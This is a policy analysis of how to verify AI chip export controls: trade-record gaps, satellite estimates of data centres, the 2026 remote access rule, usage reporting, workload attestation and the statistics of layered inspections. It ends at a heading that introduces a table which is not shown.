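When a server travels from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China an import. Statisticians compare such pairs of records to look for smuggling and errors. Each country relies on its own customs declarations, so a smuggler who falsifies only one declaration creates a mismatch between the two countries' records.

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' trade records for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

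Smuggling would explain why the gap runs in this direction. The exporter has to hide the chips from Malaysian customs, which has required permits for American AI chips since 2025. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers falsely declared as electric components for re-export to another Asian country. The buyer has less to hide, because selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out. The same server could therefore be recorded as a component in Malaysia's statistics and as a server in China's.

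Part of the gap may have innocent causes. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods and exporting countries usually leave them out, but that normally adds only a few per cent to the import figure. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January is recorded in different years by the two countries, though this matters little over a two-year period. The two customs services may also classify the same machine differently.

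Indirect routes could account for more of the mismatch. Importing countries generally record where a product was made, while exporting countries record where they believe it is going. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which resells them in Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia. The records disagree even though nobody has lied. Malaysia does make servers on a large scale. TrendForce (2025) reports that Super Micro's new capacity in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. Such shipments are innocent only if the servers contained no restricted chips or somebody had a licence to send them.

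Some countries' export figures also omit goods that only pass through a free trade zone, and smugglers use these zones. In June 2026, customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*. The servers had arrived by air and were bound for another Asian country.

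Researchers could test the indirect-route explanation by also counting Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore and seeing how much the gap shrinks. They could also measure the gap for years before the export controls, or for products that nobody has a reason to smuggle. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that customs product codes alone cannot separate AI servers from cheap laptops. But where customs data include quantities, the average price should show which dominates, since the servers at the airport were worth about $180,000 each.

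If the whole $3.2 billion were eight-GPU servers at $244,000 each, the price in Megaspeed's records, it would represent about 105,000 GPUs. The number would be lower if some of the trade was innocent. It does not include chips that reached China through other countries or were falsely described at both ends.

The comparison supports an estimate of smuggling but cannot identify individual chips, because national totals contain no serial numbers, sellers or addresses. Records of individual shipments contain such details but cover much less trade. The 50 shipments that C4ADS (2026) traced were worth less than half a per cent of the gap. BIS could still use national totals to decide where to send its few inspectors. If Malaysia's permits work, the gap should shrink. If a similar gap then opens between China and Thailand, smugglers have probably changed their route.

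### Measuring a data centre from its cooling equipment

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment limits how much computing it can do. Much of that equipment is on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts also look for backup generators and power lines, and they check permits and company announcements for planned sites.

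Cottier and Bye (2026) applied this method to one of the largest AI data centres in China, in Inner Mongolia, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so they probably do not contain powerful AI chips. The south and west zones have four buildings that appear complete and have dense cooling. Cottier and Bye calculated that these four could supply 286 megawatts (MW) to computing equipment, based on the type, size and number of cooling units.

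They then had to work out which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are moving because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the first working building to June 2025 and the third to August 2026. A local government announcement showed that the fourth had passed a completion step in September, and Epoch expects it to start running in December.

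Cooling only indicates how much a building could support, so the analysts also had to estimate how full it was. Epoch multiplied the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger area, and got 170 MW for the three working buildings. To estimate which chips were inside, Cottier and Bye looked at what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

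To compare different chips, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. A 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100, so the newer chips contribute

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000

The older ones bring the estimate to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Even so, the estimate is enough to answer Cottier and Bye's question. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's computing power if the central estimate is right, and about eight times if the top of the range is.

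The estimate is much less useful for finding smuggled chips, because the chip types come from Huawei's sales and not from the images. An eight-GPU server with Nvidia's B200 chips draws up to about 14 kilowatts (kW), or 1.8 kW per chip. The same 170 MW could therefore run about 95,000 B200s, in buildings that might look much the same from above. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, those chips would total almost 240,000 H100-equivalents, three times the published figure.

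### The smallest site a search could find

Paolo and colleagues measured detection rates for ships of different lengths, but nobody seems to have published equivalent rates for data centres or the size of the smallest one that such a search could reliably find.

Epoch estimated the first Horinger building at 42 MW, enough for nearly 30,000 chips. A careful search could probably find a purpose-built site that large, but even this is unproven, because Horinger was never hidden. Its construction began with an official ceremony, and Huawei published documents about its equipment.

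Analysts have also mapped smaller sites. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put the total capacity of more than 1,000 Chinese data centres at over 24 gigawatts (GW), an average of roughly 24 MW per site. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells this kind of data. But most commercial data centres have a known address and operator because they need customers, so measuring them is much easier than finding a building that its owner wants to hide.

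A hidden site could be much smaller and still matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a site with 5,000 chips that could share a large training run with other sites. At Horinger's rate of about 1.5 kW per chip, that site would need 7.5 MW, less than a fifth of what the first Horinger building uses. A factory or a large hospital can use a similar amount.

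Infrared images can reveal heat from an undeclared data centre, and unusually high electricity use can point to one. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published false-positive rates. It also reports that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of only 150 kW, which would be hard to notice in the electricity use of a large office building.

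Its surroundings can make a data centre harder to find in satellite images than a ship, which stands out against the water. A data centre may stand among warehouses and factories that have their own fans, generators and waste heat, and an owner could put servers inside one of them. But a data centre stays in one place, so images taken months apart can show it being built.

### Smuggled chips in ordinary buildings

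Buyers of smuggled chips may not need a hidden site. Because selling the chips is legal in China, a buyer can install them in a declared data centre alongside chips it bought lawfully. According to Epoch AI, one seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At about 1.3 kW per H100, including its share of the server, 300 chips would use only 0.4 MW, which an analyst could not detect from satellite images of a 40 MW building.

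Tankers pose a similar problem, because an image shows the ship but not where its oil came from. Investigators work out the origin by tracing the tanker back to the terminal where it loaded. They cannot trace a server that way, because it travels by lorry or aircraft in a box among thousands of other boxes.

Rented computing power is even harder to see. A company in China can use chips in Malaysia over the internet, so even a perfect survey of buildings in China would miss them. The building in Malaysia looks the same whoever the customer is, just as a photograph of a tanker does not show who chartered it. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

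### Could intelligence agencies fill the gap?

Unlike researchers, governments can intercept messages, recruit informants and task their own satellites to learn what is inside a building. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the United States secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's computing power. An informant or a stolen purchase order could identify the chips in a particular room, which no satellite can do. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well.

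Designing a verification system around secret evidence would still be unwise. Outsiders cannot check how good the evidence is, whereas anyone can download the Sentinel-1 images behind the surveys of dark vessels and repeat the count. BIS may also be unable to show the evidence to a court, a foreign government or a chipmaker without exposing its source. The long investigation before Megaspeed's blacklisting suggests that knowing about a problem does not always lead to prompt action, although that delay may have had other causes. Intelligence is more promising as a source of tips about where to inspect.

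### Do the national totals add up?

In principle, outside evidence could reveal the number of smuggled chips by subtraction:

smuggled = installed in China − legally imported − made in China

Epoch AI instead based its estimate on alleged smuggling cases and reports from China's resale market, adjusting both for undetected smuggling. It estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also explains that earlier estimates differ because the figure of about 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 counts H100-equivalents, while the figure of about 378,000 from the same analysis counts physical chips.

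Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, or nearly 1.9 million including smuggled chips. A satellite survey accurate to within 30% could put the larger total anywhere from 1.3 million to 2.4 million. Subtracting the 1.2 million from legal and domestic sources would leave a smuggled amount between about 100,000 and 1.2 million. A fairly good survey would therefore do little to narrow Epoch's range.

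Current surveys are much less complete than that. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that Epoch's data on AI supercomputers cover 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Errors at individual sites would partly cancel out in a larger survey, but a wrong assumption about cooling or chip types would skew the estimates for every site in the same direction.

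Other estimates also suggest that smuggling is extensive, but they differ on its size. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is enough power for over a million H100s, although the figure may include chips that arrived after Epoch's count ended.

### Checking what an owner declares

Outside checks can sometimes disprove a declaration even though they cannot confirm one. Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, supposedly used its servers itself. At H100 prices, its purchases would have amounted to about 82,000 GPUs, which need more than 100 MW to run. Finding no building with enough cooling for that load at the declared addresses would have shown that the declaration was false.

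A satellite image can show that a building is large enough to hold the declared chips, but not whether they are inside. An owner could move a few hundred to China without changing anything visible. Even Megaspeed's much larger discrepancy emerged from comparing import records with a count indoors. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

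## Reporting how compute is used and by whom

Nvidia's staff could count the chips at Megaspeed's sites, but they could not tell from a count whose models the chips were running. To learn that, an enforcer needs usage reporting, in which chip owners or cloud companies state who uses computing power, how much and for what. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia will pass every location check, and such rentals were usually legal until November 2026.

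### The remote access rule of November 2026

The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS concluded in January 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover cloud computing capacity. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, that American officials were mapping these rentals after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

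The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are the companies that already needed a licence to buy such chips, including the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups. The rule applies wherever the data centre is and also covers indirect access.

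A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

or about 330 of the newer B200s. Morrison Foerster explains that the count covers "linked data centers", which share work over a network as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading one customer's chips over several connected buildings.

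If a data centre starts serving such customers above the threshold after the sale, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". McGuire describes the rule as prohibiting large rentals to China, but BIS has promised to review applications case by case, so the effect will depend on how many it approves.

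Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, are exempt. That exemption will be hard to police, because a company can use the same GPUs to rank videos and to train a language model.

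The rule has a separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it exempts American-headquartered companies only if the exporter reports on the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. These reports could give BIS a record of where many chips went, which it could compare with the buyers' own inventories.

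BIS has to enforce all this through its authority over chips, because the rule does not treat cloud computing itself as an export. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data centre deals "contestable". Nanos and colleagues expect further legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control law to remote access.

### What cloud companies and developers could report

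The rule relies mostly on companies checking their own customers. Governments have used or proposed several other kinds of report, and a different party could lie in each.

| Report | What it contains | Who could falsify it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity check | Name, owners, headquarters and source of payment | The customer, or a cloud company that wants the sale | Company registers, bank records, login locations |
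| Semi-annual data centre report | Chips received, installed and removed; main users | The data centre's owner | Export records, inspections, location checks |
| Capacity audit | Computing time sold to each customer | The cloud company, or a customer that resells its time | Invoices, job records, electricity meters |
| Training-run report | Size of the run, its dates and the hardware used | The AI developer | The cloud company's records, chip counts |

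A Commerce Department proposal, published in the Federal Register in January 2024, would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records. A separate part covered customers training large AI models. BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China takes a similar approach. The law firm Pillsbury says buyers need procedures to screen out unauthorised remote users. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

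A name and a registration certificate are weak evidence of who a customer is, because forming a shell company is cheap. Megaspeed would have passed such a check, although it had received deposits from an Alibaba subsidiary, which pointed to a link with China. A good identity check would therefore also cover where the money comes from and whether the customer has a plausible use for the capacity. For example, a company with five employees and no product should have to explain why it wants 2,000 GPUs.

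In 2024, BIS created an approval scheme that lets trusted operators of large foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Approved operators report twice a year, but it can be difficult to decide who should sign the report. In guidance on a later version of the scheme, BIS noted that different parties may own the building, guard it, own the servers, run their digital security and use the computing power. BIS told the owner of the computing hardware to apply, but that company may know less about the users than the company running the cloud service does.

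A capacity audit could catch what a list of customers leaves out, because computing time has to add up. If a data centre has *N* GPUs for *T* hours, then

*N* × *T* = hours sold + hours used by the owner + idle hours

Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 GPUs, which supply 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. It has invoices for 5 million hours, used none itself, and says 1.5 million were idle. The remaining 700,000 hours would keep about 970 GPUs busy all month, more than enough to cross the remote access threshold. The company could claim that those hours were idle too, but idle GPUs draw much less power than busy ones, so electricity meter readings would be a useful check.

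The audit works less well against resale. If a Singapore customer buys 700,000 hours and resells them to a company in Shenzhen, the cloud company's books will still balance. An auditor would also have to examine the books of the customer and of anyone who bought from it.

### What happened when oil traders declared their prices

Western governments tried a similar chain of declarations with Russian oil. In December 2022 the G7, the European Union and Australia barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude sold to other countries for more than $60 a barrel. They wanted to keep the oil flowing while reducing Russia's income. Only the buyer and seller knew the price for certain, so the governments had to decide what the other companies involved should do to find it out.

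The US Treasury divided companies into three tiers. Traders, who see the oil's price, had to keep invoices or contracts. Banks and others who can sometimes obtain the price had to ask for it. If they could not get it, they needed a customer's signed statement, called an attestation, that the oil had cost no more than the cap. Shipowners and insurers, who usually don't see the price, could rely on an attestation. Companies kept these documents for five years in case the authorities asked for them. A service provider that relied in good faith on a false attestation was generally safe from penalties.

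The system therefore gave the people with the best information the strongest reason to lie, while the insurers had little way to find out. *Assessing the Impact of International Sanctions on Russian Oil Exports* (Babina, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2023) used customs data to compare declared compliance with actual prices. It found that crude leaving Russia's Pacific ports sold for well above $60, even though ships with Western owners or insurers carried some of it. This suggests violations, but customs data cannot show which company on a given voyage knew the true price.

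The United States began enforcing the cap in October 2023, ten months after it took effect, when the Treasury sanctioned the owners of two tankers, *Yasa Golden Bosphorus* and *SCF Primorye*. The Treasury said the ships had used American services while carrying crude priced above $80 and $75 a barrel, respectively.

A declaration could also state the price of the oil accurately and still hide a violation. Suppose a refinery pays $78 a barrel, and the papers show $60 for oil and $18 for freight and insurance. If freight and insurance really cost $9, the seller or an associate has collected another $9 labelled as transport. In December 2023 the governments began requiring an attestation for each loading, whereas one attestation had sometimes covered a year of business. They also allowed service providers further down the chain to demand an itemised list of transport costs.

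These changes made declarations easier to compare with market prices and freight rates, but did not affect ships that no longer used Western services. The International Group of P&I Clubs, whose members insure most of the world's shipping, told a British parliamentary committee in 2024 that about 800 tankers had left its clubs because of the cap, and that the cap looked increasingly unenforceable. The EU and Britain lowered their cap to $47.60 in September 2025, while the United States kept its cap at $60.

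Cloud companies are in much the same position as the insurers if they accept a customer's statement that it has no Chinese parent. But they have better information, because they run the servers and can see how much computing time each account uses. So BIS could require a new statement for each large contract, with a breakdown of users, and withhold protection from a cloud company whose records contradict the statement.

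Some users would still leave, as the tankers did. A Chinese company that loses access to rented Nvidia chips could turn to smuggled ones or to Huawei's.

### Reports of large training runs

Regulators have also asked AI developers to report how they use computing power. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the US government about training runs that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The reports had to cover security measures and the results of safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and total computing power. In September 2024, BIS proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

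The EU still has such a requirement. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of training a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or of learning that it will do so.

The total number of operations in a run, *C*, is roughly

*C* = *N* × *F* × *U* × *t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *F* is each chip's maximum speed, *U* is the share of that speed the developer achieves, and *t* is the running time. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a common training format. At 40% of that speed, 32,000 H100s would take about 90 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup>.

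An outsider might be able to count the chips from a building's cooling equipment, but would have to guess the rest. If *U* could be anywhere from 25% to 50% and the run could have lasted 60 to 120 days, the same 32,000 chips could have performed between 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the outsider could not tell whether the developer had crossed the American threshold.

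Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computing power used to train Anthropic's models had typically been too high. This is some evidence that such guesses go wrong in practice, so it is hard to argue that outside estimates could replace reports from developers. But his statement is itself a developer's report about its own training, and a developer that wants to stay below a threshold has a reason to give a low figure.

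Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The 2023 threshold would therefore have missed them. A lower threshold would cover more models but also more companies. Developers could also argue over what to count, such as failed experiments or the computing power used to generate training data.

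The best check on a developer's training report is probably the record of the cloud company that supplied the chips. If a developer declares a 60-day run on 10,000 GPUs but its cloud company billed it for 30,000, someone should ask what the other 20,000 were doing. Large developers that own their data centres have no outside supplier to provide this record.

### Could the chips report what they are running?

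Several researchers have looked for ways to verify a workload without relying on the owner's word. The simplest is to classify it from the outside. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies can often distinguish training from other work using information they already have, such as the number of chips, the length of the job and the traffic between chips. Large training runs usually need thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. Classifying workloads this way needs no new hardware and would help to check who qualifies for the exemption for recommender systems, but a customer who knew the test could disguise its traffic, though doing so would slow the job.

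Shavit (2023) proposed a more demanding method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts.)
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, the code and intermediate copies of the model.
3. An inspector picks chips at random and reads their fingerprints.
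4. The developer shows which declared run produced those weights, and the inspector repeats short stretches of it to see whether the results match.

The inspector would not need to examine many chips. If a hidden run uses a share *q* of the chips in a data centre, the chance that a random sample of *s* chips includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*s*</sup>

If a hidden run uses 760 of 10,000 chips, *q* is 7.6%, and a sample of 38 chips would find it about 95% of the time. This assumes that the owner can't alter the records or stop the chips from recording fingerprints. It also assumes that every chip is on the inspector's list, which smuggled chips would not be on.

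Repeating the training is also an imperfect check because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different GPUs. The inspector has to tolerate small mismatches, and a cheat can try to hide within that tolerance. Jia and colleagues proposed an early version of this check, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. Fang and colleagues' *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) showed how to forge proofs that passed it.

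A zero-knowledge proof would avoid much of this trouble, because it lets a developer prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or the model. But producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) built a system, Kaizen, that needed 15 minutes to prove each training step for a model with 10 million weights. Leading language models have many thousands of times more weights and train for a great many steps.

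Attestation is the most mature part, since recent Nvidia GPUs can already sign statements about their own firmware. Such a statement could prove that a chip is running approved monitoring software, but not that the software can recognise a disguised training run. Shavit's method therefore needs secure firmware and a test against people trying to evade it before trials, while classification by cloud companies looks ready for trials now.

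### The confidentiality objection

Usage records contain valuable secrets. A competitor could infer from a sudden rise in a developer's computing time that a new model is coming, and a list of a cloud company's customers would help its rivals poach them. A foreign hospital or ministry may also not want the US government to know how much AI it uses. Some customers might move to non-American clouds, where BIS would learn less about them.

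One reply is that enforcers need very little of this information. To apply the remote access rule, BIS needs to know who controls a large customer and whether its use exceeds the threshold, but it does not need to see prompts, training data or model weights. The cloud company could report only accounts above, say, half the threshold, and keep the detailed records in case an inspector requests them. Smaller customers would then stay out of the reports, but a larger buyer could also avoid being reported by splitting its work among many accounts, unless the cloud company checked for common owners.

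Cryptography can help inspectors check the detailed records. A cloud company could give BIS a hash of each day's usage log. A hash is a short code computed from the log that does not reveal its contents, and an altered log would produce a different code. An inspector could later ask for the logs from a few random days and use the hashes to check whether the company had changed them. A log that was false from the start would still pass, so the inspector would also have to compare the logs with invoices and electricity use.

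A third party could hold the data instead of BIS, as auditors do with company accounts. That would reassure foreign customers who distrust the US government, but an auditor paid by the cloud company may be reluctant to find problems. Encryption that hides a customer's work from the cloud company also protects secrets, but it makes the workload harder for the company to classify.

Secrecy also makes outside checking harder. The researchers who traced Russian oil off Romania and Greece had to work without the confidential reports that ships send to their flag states. If usage reports are also confidential, outsiders won't be able to find the errors that BIS misses. BIS could publish national totals and the number of audits that found a discrepancy without naming any customer. Outsiders could then at least judge whether anyone was checking.

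## How many independent checks are enough

Every check on AI chips has a gap, so enforcers will have to combine several. The benefit depends partly on the number of checks, but more on whether a single trick could defeat them all.

### CSET's comparison of location checks

In CSET's September 2026 study, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared location checks and found that only delay-based checks and physical inspections met all four of their criteria. The methods they rejected included video inspections, inventory management tools and mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends in a chip.

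The team then compared how many smuggled chips the two methods find per dollar. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many smuggled chips it should detect. Physical inspections did not find more chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any scenario. The advantage of delay-based checks should grow as companies install more chips, because a landmark server can time another thousand replies at little extra cost, while an inspector needs to spend more days travelling.

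The result is clear, but the scenarios all come from one model, and running it another 10 million times won't reveal a way of cheating that it leaves out. Comparing what each check finds per dollar also doesn't settle which check to add second. Suppose $1 million spent on delay-based checks finds 60 of 100 diverted chips, and the same sum spent on inspections finds 30. The inspections add nothing if those 30 are all among the 60, but they raise the total to 90 if the 30 are chips that nobody ever switched on.

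CSET recommends using both, but Feldgoise and his colleagues are cautious about delay-based checks. They expect a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and think the method's "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A chip could therefore move to another data centre across town and still pass the check.

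Feldgoise told Tavenner that evading the checks would cost smugglers money, but that nobody can know how much smuggling this would prevent. He said the goal of enforcement is to disrupt large smuggling rings, since stopping every smuggler is impossible. His team advises BIS not to settle on one method too early. Companies could first choose any qualifying method, and after a testing period BIS could require one or keep the choice open.

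### Visiting, filming or recalling a chip

Avellar and Grunewald describe four ways for an inspector to check a chip without timing its reply. The ratings in the table are theirs.

| Method | What happens | Main cost | Main weakness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Inspectors count and test a random sample of chips | Travel and skilled staff | Staged equipment | High |
| Fixed cameras | Inspectors watch a live feed from inside the data centre | Installing secure cameras | Synthetic video | Medium |
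| Directed walkthrough | Staff carry a camera wherever the auditor tells them | Staff time | Synthetic video | Medium |
| Random return | The owner ships a named chip within 24 to 48 hours | Secure storage and trained staff at US posts abroad | Replicas and swapped serial numbers | High |

Site visits give the inspector the most freedom, but they take so much labour that Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would fully close the agency's resource gap. An inspector also needs to know which chips should be in the building. BIS's export records show how many chips a company has received over the years, not how many it has now, and only certain approved data centres have to keep inventory logs.

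Audits also work better when the owner doesn't expect them. Rehman objects that the March version of the Chip Security Act calls only for "periodic" audits, which would allow visits on predictable dates. An owner who knows the date can remove incriminating equipment or borrow chips for the day.

Video avoids the travel, but software can now generate a convincing fake feed in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors make requests the staff can't prepare for, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. Each fixed camera should have its own cryptographic identity and be in view of another camera, so that anyone who tampers with it is filmed. The cameras that nuclear inspectors use are not on general sale. The closest commercial model that Avellar and Grunewald found has the necessary identity features, but they could not confirm that it records where and when it took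 each picture.

A return request lets an inspector examine the chip itself. The owner would send it to an American embassy, consulate or trade office in the same country, and BIS could lend a replacement. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small, citing a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. This argument works where there are many chips. At that rate, owners in a country with a million GPUs would replace about 4,500 a year anyway, so 300 returns would add only 7%. In a country with 100,000 GPUs, 300 returns would add two-thirds.

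CSET rejected mail-in inspections as insecure, while Avellar and Grunewald rate random returns as highly effective. They may be applying different standards, because Avellar and Grunewald count a method as useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion remains possible. How well random returns work also depends on who is cheating. A reseller who has already sold a chip to a stranger in Shenzhen will struggle to get it back within two days, but a company that still controls its chips there can put one on a four-hour flight to Kuala Lumpur. Avellar and Grunewald would require a well-known courier to make it harder to ship the chip from somewhere else, but the company could fly the chip in first and then hand it to the courier.

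### How large a sample has to be

No public trial has measured how often these checks fail, so the figures in the calculations that follow are illustrations. If *p* is the share of registered chips that smugglers have diverted, and *d* is the chance that a check exposes a diverted chip, then the chance that *n* random checks expose at least one is

1 − (1 − *pd*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of chips are diverted and the check never misses, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one diverted chip. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well for three million chips as for 100,000. The table shows the results for imperfect checks.

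| Chance that a check exposes a diverted chip | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | about 300 |
| 80% | 91% | about 370 |
| 50% | 78% | about 600 |
| 20% | 45% | about 1,500 |

A mediocre check is therefore still useful if it is practical to repeat many times. But the calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. An inspector who misses one well-made replica will probably also miss another 300 from the same workshop.

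Rare diversion is harder to find. If smugglers have taken one chip in a thousand, 300 perfect checks have only a 26% chance of finding any, and an enforcer would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Even if all 300 chips pass, the share diverted could still be close to 1%, or nearly 10,000 chips out of a million.

Inspectors also check chips one building at a time, and smuggled chips tend to come from the same few owners. Suppose one data centre in a hundred has sold all its chips. If inspectors choose three data centres at random and count 100 chips in each, they make 300 checks but have only a 3% chance of visiting the one that sold its chips. Delay-based checks and random returns avoid this problem because BIS can pick chips one at a time from the whole registry. Visits work better once there is evidence suggesting which building to choose.

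### Why a fourth check may add little

Imagine that a diverted chip has a 30% chance of escaping a delay-based check, a 40% chance of escaping an audit of the owner's usage records, and a 50% chance of escaping an inspection. If escaping one check makes a chip no more likely to escape the others, the chance of escaping all three is

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06

So three rather poor checks would together catch 94% of diverted chips. This is the usual argument for using several checks, and it depends on the checks failing independently.

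A common-cause failure is one event or one deception that defeats several checks at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something defeats all three, for instance because the owner has bribed the company that runs them. The chance of escaping becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.154

or about 15%, two and a half times as high. Adding a fourth independent check that misses half of diverted chips would lower this only to 12.7% if the same bribe defeated that check too. No number of additional checks of that kind could bring it below 10%. Halving the chance of the common-cause failure would bring it down to 10.7% with the original three checks.

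An agency with money for one more safeguard should first find out what its existing checks have in common. Moving one of three existing checks to a different operator might do more good than adding a fourth run by the same one.

### Why false alarms call for a second check

Most chips are where they should be, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. If 10,000 out of a million chips were diverted, a test that flags 80% of diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 8,000 true alerts and 9,900 false ones. An investigator who followed up alerts at random would find no diversion more than half the time.

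If BIS acts only when a second, independent test with the same error rates agrees, the numbers change:

| Rule for acting | Diverted chips flagged | Honest chips flagged | Diverted chips missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test raises an alarm | 8,000 | 9,900 | 2,000 |
| Both tests raise an alarm | 6,400 | 99 | 3,600 |
| Either test raises an alarm | 9,600 | about 19,700 | 400 |

Requiring the checks to agree makes nearly every alert genuine, but it misses another 1,600 diverted chips. The calculation for layers used the opposite rule, under which an alarm from any one check is enough. With the same tests, an agency cannot get both the low miss rate of that rule and the low false alarm rate of requiring agreement.

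BIS could require more evidence for more serious responses. An alarm from either test could lead to a minor step, such as another measurement or a question to the owner. Sending an inspector could require both tests to agree, or some other reason for suspicion. Blacklisting a company should require more than that, since it can ruin an honest business. Grouping alerts by data centre would also save effort, because an inspector who goes to look for one missing chip can look for all the others registered there.

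False alarms can also share a cause. Suppose half of the 9,900 come from registry entries that nobody updated after a sale, and both tests compare chips against the registry. The second test would then repeat all 4,950 of those errors, along with about 50 others. BIS would have 6,400 true alerts and 5,000 false ones, hardly better than before. Correcting the registry would help honest owners more than adding a third test.

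### Which checks fail together

Two checks that look different can still depend on the same thing. The table lists four shared dependencies in chip verification and, for each one, a check that avoids it.

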